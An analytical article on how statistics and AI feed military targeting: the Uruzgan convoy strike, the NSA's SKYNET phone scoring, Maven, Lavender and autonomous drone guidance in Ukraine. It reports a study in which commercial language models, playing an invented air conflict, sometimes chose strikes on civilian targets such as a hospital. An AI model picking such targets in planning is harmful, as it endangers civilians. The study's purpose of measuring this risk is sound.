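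The crew also took ordinary conduct as proof of a threat. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator said that this was what the Taliban did. When the pilot could see no rifles under the men's clothes, he said they were hiding them. The crew described a warm patch in the back of the truck as "all their guns".

An observation should change the odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Devout Afghan farmers pray at dawn just as devout insurgents do, so the prayer should have barely changed the odds. Failing to see rifles should have lowered the odds of an attack at least a little. Instead, the crew showed confirmation bias, as in the Kabul strike of 2021, and counted almost everything in favour of the explanation they already held.

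The vehicles' route was even better evidence against an attack. Around 06:50 two jets flew over loudly, and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The controller said the people in it might be trying to outflank his team or to avoid contact. At 07:10 the analysts concluded that the convoy was leaving. One told the crew that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces [the troops in Khod] to be flanking". The analyst had tracked the convoy on a digital map and seen it drive past every road it could have taken to attack.

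The pilot never passed this assessment on. He later said he had made the most conservative call, meaning the one that kept the troops safe. At dawn the convoy had been six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops, and an hour later it was about 11 kilometres away. When investigators asked whether the people in the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, the controller said they could have "travelled north".

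How the captain justified the strike also affected who had to approve it. He would have needed clearance from above to attack someone as a "high-value individual", a senior figure the military was hunting, but he could approve an attack on an imminent threat himself. The controller remembered him as still believing that a Taliban commander was in the convoy, while the captain said he had ruled that out. In either case, he used imminent threat as the justification for the strike.

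People outside the drone crew also came to treat a possible threat as an actual one. At 05:45 the controller announced an "AirTIC", an informal request for aircraft in case fighting broke out. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a "TIC", or troops in contact, which meant fighting had started. One crew took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in with heavy weapons.

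Later that morning the captain ordered the attack, and a helicopter, not the Predator, fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopter crew stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were there. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Holder and colleagues give 27 dead, and the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) gives at least 15.

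The investigating general, Timothy McHale, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts for failing to analyse the situation for the captain. The US Air Force (2010) stressed that the failures of communication and decision-making involved ground units as well as its own crew.

Some of the suspicion was reasonable. The intercepts were evidence that insurgents were gathering. Afghan soldiers with local knowledge said nobody came down from there at night with headlights on. The captain said some Afghan fighters were as young as 12. McHale praised him for waiting several hours. If the convoy had been an attacking force and the crew had dismissed it, the team in Khod might have died.

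Holder and colleagues argue that the crew and the ground team were building a legal rationale before the attack, and that it would have held whoever was in the vehicles. They find this more troubling than a rogue operation. But the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, so the rationale for any lawful strike would hold even if the people targeted were not who the crew believed they were. The argument is stronger as a description of what the crew searched for. They kept looking for weapons, which would have permitted a strike, and put much less effort into looking for evidence that would have ruled one out.

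### Scoring phones in Pakistan

A person can stop to ask whether a particular convoy is leaving, but a program that scores millions of people has to rely on what they have in common with known suspects. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) made public slides from June 2012 in which analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) describe how they used such a program to look for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

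The team searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers and SIM cards) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several selectors, so this is not a count of people. For each selector, the team measured 80 features of travel and phone use. Known couriers, for example, travelled more than typical phone users.

The people training the program had only seven known courier phones to work with. They left out each phone in turn, trained the program on the other six and checked how highly it scored the one left out. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to couriers.

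Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. When the threshold was set low enough to catch half of the couriers, one version also flagged 20% of the ordinary phones, which would be 11 million in the full data. They then tried a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their votes. It caught half of the couriers with a false-alarm rate of 0.18%.

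To get more examples, the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%. That is eight phones in 100,000, and another random sample could easily have given five or 12. Because the team had picked the new examples partly by their travel, the program was partly learning what the team already believed couriers did.

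Patrick Ball, a data scientist cited by E-International Relations, warned that testing a program on the same records used to train it makes the results look far too good. The NSA team avoided this for the seven couriers by leaving each one out of the training data when testing the program on that courier. The slides don't show whether the team used the same 100,000 ordinary phones for both training and testing, which would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

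Even if the rates are correct, a rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms, a figure also given in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* A rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. *Death by Data* gives 15,000 because it applies the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones on the slides.

To find out what share of the flagged phones would be genuine, one also needs to know how many genuine targets there are. If *N* is the number of phones, *T* the number of genuine targets, *h* the share of targets the program catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

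genuine share = (*T* × *h*) ÷ (*T* × *h* + (*N* − *T*) × *f*)

Nobody has published *T*. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1,000 of the phones belonged to genuine targets and that the program caught half. It would then flag 500 phones correctly. At the higher false-alarm rate, those 500 would be among about 99,500 flagged phones, or 0.5%. At the lower rate they would be among about 4,900, or 10%. Other assumptions give very different results:

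| Assumed genuine targets | Correctly flagged | Genuine share at 0.18% | Genuine share at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

A flag from the program is strong evidence. At the lower rate, a courier's phone is 6,250 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one. In the farmhouse example, a radar signal only six times as likely near a launcher was enough to tip the odds, because launchers were already fairly common in that district. Here the evidence is a thousand times stronger, but only 1,000 of the 55 million phones belong to targets, so nine in ten flagged phones still belong to somebody else.

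The team also ran the program on the full 55 million. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had selected them for collection. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It suggests that the program found the kind of phone that interested the agency, but a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier.

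Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides label him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. According to E-International Relations, he had interviewed Osama bin Laden twice and regularly met militants for his work. The program may have measured his movements perfectly and still given him a high score, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda can travel in much the same way as a courier who works for it.

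The slides record a test. The team called its findings preliminary and did not mention strikes. According to Popular Science, nobody outside the agency knows whether it later improved the method, dropped it or used it. According to Just Security, such a program probably did not choose targets alone, and its output was more likely one source among several. The article finds no legal reason to treat that output differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. The important factors are how much weight people give the output and whether they check it.

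Whether the error rate is acceptable also depends on what the list could be used for. If one flagged phone in ten belonged to a courier, the list would be excellent for an agency deciding whose phone to watch next, but indefensible as grounds for killing the people on it. Even a correctly flagged person would be a courier, who might not be a lawful target under the Red Cross's interpretation of the law.

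### What was already statistical

Long before armed forces used machine learning widely, they judged individuals by what they believed was usual among similar people, most clearly when deciding whether someone was a combatant. A signature strike treats someone as a militant because he behaves as militants do, and the category "military-age male" groups people by traits that fighters tend to share.

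Judgements of intent often worked the same way. In Uruzgan, the controller reasoned that in such a poor area people with vehicles were "well-off and supported by the Taliban or Taliban themselves". The Afghan troops' remark about headlights was also a generalisation. Both were claims about how often something was true, but nobody had counted. SKYNET at least came with an error rate that outsiders could multiply by 55 million, while the controller's rule about vehicles had no known error rate.

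The prediction was also partly statistical, since the troops had seen reinforcements arrive like that before an attack. But the analyst who followed the convoy on a map considered which roads these particular vehicles could still take to reach Khod, and her answer was better than the troops' generalisation from past cases.

How many errors to accept was a human decision, not a statistical finding. The NSA team described their false-alarm rates as very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them", and somebody had to decide whether missing half was acceptable. The pilot in Nevada made a similar decision, that wrongly calling the convoy harmless was a worse mistake than wrongly calling it a threat.

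Recognising objects in drone video still depended on people looking at screens. The Pentagon next set out to automate that part of the work.

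## Software that finds, combines and ranks targets

In 2017 Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, put Marine colonel Drew Cukor in charge of a team that would bring machine learning into military operations. Its main effort, Project Maven, began as an experiment in using software to find objects in drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes analysts searching this footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Officials presented Maven as an intelligence tool, but according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, the aim from the start was to speed up the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

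Maven now covers many of those steps, and other armed forces have similar systems. The software does several different jobs, some of which involve much more judgement than others.

### From an image to a ranked list

The software first runs a detector, a model trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. Given a new image, the detector draws its own boxes, each with a label such as "lorry" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

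People choose the list of labels long before the first flight, and a typical detector can only pick from that list. If the list includes "launcher" and "lorry" but nothing for a fairground ride on a trailer, the detector will label the ride a launcher or a lorry, or miss it.

People also choose and label the training images, which takes a lot of work. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images by hand for Maven, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. A single algorithm might need 10,000 images, and the review of Manson's book reports that in 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Companies now sell detection as a service. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports a contract under which the satellite company Maxar finds aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars for an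 American intelligence agency within hours of taking the pictures.

A detector can produce far more boxes than anyone wants to look at, many with low scores, so somebody sets a threshold and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of drone video contains 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them rocket launchers, and the detector gives every vehicle a launcher score.

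| Threshold | Launchers shown | Launchers missed | Other vehicles shown | Share of boxes that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 192 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds ten more launchers and adds 50 false alarms, or five for each extra launcher. Lowering it again to 0.5 finds another eight and adds 132 false alarms, or more than 16 for each extra launcher. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each box, checking them all takes 80 minutes at 0.9 and eight hours at 0.5.

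As with the phone scores in Pakistan, the right threshold depends on what people will use the list for. A threshold of 0.5 might suit staff deciding where to send a drone for a second look, but staff planning an attack can't rely on the detector alone even at 0.9.

The list also gets worse when real targets become rarer. If only five launchers remain in the district, the same detector at 0.9 will show about three launchers and ten other vehicles, so the share of correct boxes drops from 75% to 23%.

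People looking at the screen can dismiss false alarms, but they can't spot a launcher that the software doesn't show them. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, uses the term "triage trap" for the way such software can determine which options a commander sees.

The software next has to work out which sightings are of the same object. Suppose a drone reports a vehicle's position with a typical error of 30 metres, and a radar reports a vehicle nearby with a typical error of 40 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the distance between the two reports is √(30² + 40²), or 50 metres. Two reports 60 metres apart could easily describe the same vehicle, but if they were 200 metres apart, there would probably be two vehicles.

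This works well in an empty desert. But in a lorry park, a dozen vehicles may stand within 60 metres of the position the radar reports, and the calculated match is almost as good for the wrong lorry as for the right one. If the software picks the wrong one, it treats everything the radar recorded as evidence about that lorry.

Software can also link a sighting to stored records, such as the past use of a building, the owner of a phone or the name that goes with a face. Wood and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, an American company that says it holds 2 billion face images from Russian social media, offered Ukraine its facial recognition software, whose overall reliability remains unclear.

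Correctly joined records can still mislead if one of them is out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that former officials blamed stale data for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Joining records can also lead to circular reporting. Software could catch this better than people do, but only if every report states where it came from.

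Finally, the software ranks the candidates. The formulas in real systems are not public. As a simple example, suppose staff give a launcher a value of 10 and a supply lorry a value of 5, and the software multiplies each value by the detector's score. A possible launcher with a score of 0.6 gets 6 points, while an almost certain supply lorry with a score of 0.95 gets 4.75. An officer working down the list would therefore reach the less certain target first. Expected harm to civilians affects the order only if someone has included it in the formula.

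Some systems also suggest what to attack with. Newsmax describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official explained how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assesses the available forces and gives the commander options.

Each of these jobs takes over or assists something that doctrine already described:

| Job of the software | Doctrinal activity | What people chose beforehand |
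|---|---|---|
| Detect and label objects | Processing and some analysis | Labels and training images |
| Hide low scores | Evaluation | Threshold |
| Match sightings | Integration | Assumed sensor errors and the largest gap to accept |
| Join records | Integration and comparison with known facts | Databases, and how old a record may be |
| Rank candidates | Target prioritization | Value of each target type and weight given to civilian harm |
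| Suggest a weapon and pass on the request | Capabilities analysis, force assignment and dissemination | Available forces and who must approve |

How much interpretation the software does depends largely on the labels it applies. "Vehicle" describes what is in the picture, while "rocket launcher" and "militant" are judgements about what a vehicle is for and what a person's status is. All three can appear on a screen in the same kind of box with the same kind of score, so an officer could easily treat them as equally well founded.

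### How well Maven works

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes in detail how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the current version, the Maven Smart System. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise.

The system draws on data from many sensors, including commercial and military satellites. Its algorithms highlight images for analysts to review and help soldiers identify and choose targets. It then sends each request up the chain of command for approval and stores the damage assessments afterwards. The corps refined it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles.

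Probasco reports that the corps performed as well as the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. It had the support of more than 2,000 people, while the corps used about 20.

The saving in staff is impressive, but it comes from comparing exercises with a war. Units in an exercise fire at practice targets, and their staff face less danger and their sensors less deception than in a war. Probasco also avoided operational details because the military still uses the system, and she gives no error rates for either cell. So the comparison is good evidence that software saves labour, but it doesn't establish that 20 people with Maven make as few mistakes as 2,000 people without it.

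*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's work for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. But the saving in her comparison was in staff, with one-hundredth as many people achieving the same performance.

Army leaders want to make targeting decisions much faster. According to Probasco, they hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

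Useful accuracy figures are scarce. Livingstone gave Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%. To use such a figure, a reader would need to know when and in what conditions it was measured, which objects it covers, and whether it counts missed objects, false alarms or both. In the threshold example, the same detector finds 60% of the launchers at one setting and 96% at another.

Conditions affect how well the algorithms work. Soldiers told Probasco's team that the algorithms got worse when the weather changed, and that developers then improved them. An undated DeepLearning.AI article, *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate fell elsewhere. In Ukraine, according to the review of Manson's book, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Both are ordinary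 in a war in Ukraine but would be rare in a collection of images from the Middle East.

A correct detection can also lead to a harmful strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He said his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press.

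The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander mistakenly judged it to be a threat. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, and during a raid there is little time to find out who is inside. A detector that finds more objects gives commanders more decisions of this kind to make.

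Shabibi also finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair challenge to those claims, but the rise in civilian deaths in the article's title is weaker evidence that Maven caused harm, because the number of strikes and the location of the fighting also change from year to year.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven had become part of routine operations by 2024. OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (February 2024) cited Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She said Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea and had helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

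In 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, meaning a formal, continuing programme (CSET, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, April 2026). By September the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

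The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed. Newsmax, citing CSIS, reports a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Officials confirmed that they were using AI but described its role in general terms. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March video that AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). His spokesman told Bloomberg that the tools were meant to help experts and that their use followed American policy, doctrine and law. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of that report, the spokesman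 said that software screened incoming data first, which had freed people to do deeper analysis.

Manson gives larger numbers, as reported by GZERO Media (2026). She says Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds and could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. She also says the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check its results.

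These figures measure different things, because processing a target is not the same as attacking it. The reported pace of attacks in Iran after three weeks was at most a tenth of the 5,000 targets that Maven could supposedly handle. Something other than Maven's capacity probably limited the number of attacks, perhaps aircraft, munitions, approvals or a lack of worthwhile targets.

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one officer decides on every target in turn, starting from nothing. Headquarters can work on many targets at once, and staffs usually prepare the targets for the first day of a war well in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anybody spent on a target. Still, at that rate, a careful review of each target would require a very large number of people or a very large amount of preparation.

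Nobody outside the military can say how often Maven was wrong in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on its performance, according to Newsmax. The public also doesn't know how many of the targets Maven found first, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or what thresholds they used. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what role AI played in selecting targets and when people reviewed its output. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) added further questions in November.

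The claims of the system's makers are hard to judge without such numbers. Palantir's chief executive said in December 2024 that Maven had "really changed the history of the world". A review of Manson's book in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, dismissed this as corporate hyperbole but noted that Maven had reportedly supported the war in Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president.

### The Gospel, Lavender and Delta

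Israel has used two systems to produce targeting recommendations in Gaza. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings, while Lavender is about people.

Much of what the public knows about the Gospel and Lavender comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, which reported on the Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024. The Lavender report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

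The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the account of targets being approved within seconds was probably wrong. They cite a 2024 report by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* and conclude that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and say the controversy is outside the scope of their paper. The officers' testimony and the later reporting could both be partly true if practice differed between units or over time.

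The dispute matters because the two accounts point to different problems. If officers had 20 seconds, the obvious remedy is more time. If commanders had accepted a low level of confidence, more time would help much less, since an officer could study a name for an hour and still approve it on weak evidence. The most important decision would then be the choice of threshold, which somebody made before any name came up.

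Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the 10% figure a false positive rate, which strictly means the share of non-militants whom the system marks. Gaza had roughly 2 million people, so a 10% false positive rate would have meant about 200,000 wrongly marked people, more than five times the total Lavender reportedly marked. The figure makes more sense as the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which would be up to 3,700 out of 37,000. Even that share depends on whom the army counted as a militant, and the Red Cross and the United States disagree about who should count.

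Delta is Ukraine's best-known system of this kind. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukrainian forces use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine and search data from battlefield sensors and to get recommendations.

### Language models in the targeting process

A detector turns images into labels, while a language model works mainly with text, so it can summarise reports, answer an officer's questions in plain English and draft a plan. Newsmax reports that these abilities opened Maven to many more users, and that Anthropic's Claude supplied them at the time of the Iran war. The Pentagon was already looking for a replacement, because Anthropic had demanded that nobody use its model for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates.

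It is less clear how much of the targeting work the model did. Republic World writes that Claude analysed intelligence, ranked targets by importance and assessed the results of strikes, but doesn't say how it knows. If the model only summarised reports, an analyst could compare the summaries with the originals, but if it ranked the targets, it influenced which ones people looked at first.

Language models also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI often errs by producing plausible but false statements. If a detector labels a cow as a tank, the analyst can check the image. But a summary that leaves out the sentence about a family in the farmhouse may read just as well as a correct one.

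The Pentagon has also been buying such models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts with language-model developers. One is Thunderforge, a project from March 2025 that is supposed to draft plans and orders and play out courses of action for two American commands, with human oversight built in. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems that could work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks on their own.

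In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a project called Agent Network in its new AI strategy, covering AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That phrase does not specify which steps an agent would take alone and which it would only prepare for a person. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, describes the project as putting agents into command systems such as Maven.

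Drinkall's own experiment tested which targets language models choose. It used GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, made by three companies that had contracts with the Pentagon. In each simulation, one model made the decisions for all six invented countries facing an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Between turns, another model, called the world model, summarised what had happened.

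Half of the actions on the list were strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase. Five hit "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a power facility. The other five hit civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

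| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models that showed a statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes. Both GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to order at least one civilian strike. The models did not differ reliably in how often they hit dual-use targets, and the region made little difference to civilian strikes.

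Drinkall also gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

The list identified the hospital as civilian, and the model still selected it for a strike, so better cameras or detectors would not have prevented these errors.

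In each simulation, six countries could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252. If the models had picked at random from the list of actions, they would have ordered 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 ordered fewer than four, so the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But LLaMA-3.1's rate of 1.4% per action still produced at least one such strike in two-thirds of its simulations. A planning tool that makes hundreds of suggestions would need a far lower rate, or somebody who reliably catches the bad ones.

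The experiment can't show how a military system would behave. Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the invented crisis left out much of the uncertainty of war. He didn't compare the models with human officers, who might also have ordered some of these strikes. He tested ordinary commercial versions of three models, and companies have since replaced all three with newer ones. He didn't test Claude, the model inside Maven during the Iran war.

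The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model had the same list and the same crisis. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning partly means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right, and it means that a procurement office may make part of that choice before any commander sees a target. The law still applies only to people, so if a language model suggests attacking a hospital and a commander approves, it is the commander who can violate the rule of distinction.

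## Drones that finish an attack themselves, and the rules on human judgement

A crew with a working link to its drone can watch the target until the weapon hits, and can sometimes steer the weapon away at the last moment. Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their link because both sides jam radio signals, and because hills or houses can block the signal when a drone flies low. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, which is onboard software that flies the last part of the attack without the operator.

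### After the link drops

The operator sees a vehicle in the drone's video, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. In a simple version, software on the drone stores what the marked patch of the image looks like. In each new frame, it searches near where the vehicle should be, finds the patch that matches best and steers to keep that patch in view. The camera, computer and motors are all on the drone, so this keeps working after the radio link is lost. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the example of the Ukrainian TFL-1, which can carry on alone if jamming cuts the data link after a human has chosen the target.

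The operator has delegated tracking the marked object to the software. The software doesn't need to identify the object as a rocket launcher, and it would track a haystack just as well if the operator had marked one. The operator and whoever supplied the intelligence still decide whether the object is a lawful target and worth using a drone on.

Tracking can still fail. If a lorry of the same colour passes in front of the target, the software may start following the lorry instead. The target also looks larger as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its stored picture of the target, and each update can include some of the background. An operator with a working link would notice that the drone had drifted off the target and correct it.

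She could also call off the attack. Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres a second. If it loses its link 500 metres from the target, it flies alone for 20 seconds. If the link fails two kilometres away, it flies alone for 80 seconds. In that time the family from the farmhouse could walk out to the vehicle. The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack would do little to protect them, because an operator whose screen has gone blank can't see that anything has changed, and a simple tracker does not detect civilians.

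Artillery has always had this problem, because gunners cannot recall a shell. Before firing, they have to judge whether the scene is likely to change while the shell is in the air. A drone operator who expects jamming has to make the same judgement, and the longer the drone will fly alone, the more her decision depends on prediction.

### When the drone may search or choose

If the target vehicle disappears behind a barn, the software may look for the vehicle that most resembles its stored picture. The software is still looking for the same vehicle, but it now has to identify it again and may pick a similar one that was already parked there.

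The operator might instead tell the drone to attack any rocket launcher it finds in a certain valley in the next 20 minutes. She has chosen a type of target, an area and a period, but not a specific object. The software determines which objects fit, and if it finds several, it needs a rule for which to attack first.

| What the operator specifies | What the software settles | Type of weapon |
|---|---|---|
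| One marked vehicle | Where that vehicle is in each new frame | Semi-autonomous |
| One marked vehicle, which the drone may look for again if it loses it | Whether the vehicle it finds is the same one | Semi-autonomous in intention, but a wrong match means that nobody selected the target |
| A type of target, an area and a period | Whether each object is of that type | Autonomous |
| Several types and an order of priority | Which objects qualify and which to attack first | Autonomous |

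A drone that searches needs a detector like the ones in the previous section, and the share of correct attacks again depends on how common real targets are. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In a small search area with two launchers and 50 other vehicles, it would flag 1.8 launchers and 0.5 other vehicles on average, so about 22% of the flagged vehicles would not be launchers. If the operator enlarges the area to include 500 other vehicles but still only two launchers, that share rises to about 74%. The detector is the same in both cases, so limits on area and time can matter as much as its quality.

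The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its main objection on this loss of knowledge. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". This fairly describes the search in the valley, but not an attack in which the operator has marked one vehicle and the drone stays locked on to it.

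### What is known about their use in Ukraine

According to Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, Ukrainian units began using AI terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, on short-range explosive quadcopters. Fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front followed in 2026.

Most of this guidance seems to be the kind where a person picks the target. KSE Institute (2026), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, listed terminal guidance among the technologies to prioritise, but noted in March that AI in Ukraine's defence sector was still "mainly human-in-the-loop". A human-in-the-loop system cannot attack until a person acts. An earlier study, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack.

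CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that a typical mission with one small attack drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, so both militaries have a strong incentive to use fewer people on each mission. Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. But recognition alone doesn't make a drone autonomous, because the software may only draw a box on the operator's screen and leave the choice to her.

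Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same analysis, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than doing everything. They also argue that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now, and a Russian lead supports that argument.

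None of these sources estimates the share of strikes in which the drone chose the target. Outsiders would struggle to establish such a figure, because a destroyed lorry looks the same whether an operator or software chose it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The best evidence would be the drone's records, if they survived and the military released them.

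Reliability is equally uncertain. Trench Art describes AI as able to steer a drone to a precise hit after the operator has lost contact, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that such drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The two may have been describing different drones or different stages of development. A parked vehicle is also much easier to track than one that turns and accelerates.

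A hit rate would also be easy to misread. If jamming defeats most attacks by ordinary drones, drones with terminal guidance could hit far more often and still miss frequently. And a strike on a farmer's van would count as a hit if the operator had marked the van.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon tells them apart by whether an operator selects the target, so a drone that loses its link but keeps following a vehicle the operator marked would normally count as semi-autonomous.

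Under the 2012 edition, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost contact, for example because of jamming, it was not to attack a target that no authorised operator had selected. An American drone that started choosing its own targets when jammed would therefore have been outside the semi-autonomous category.

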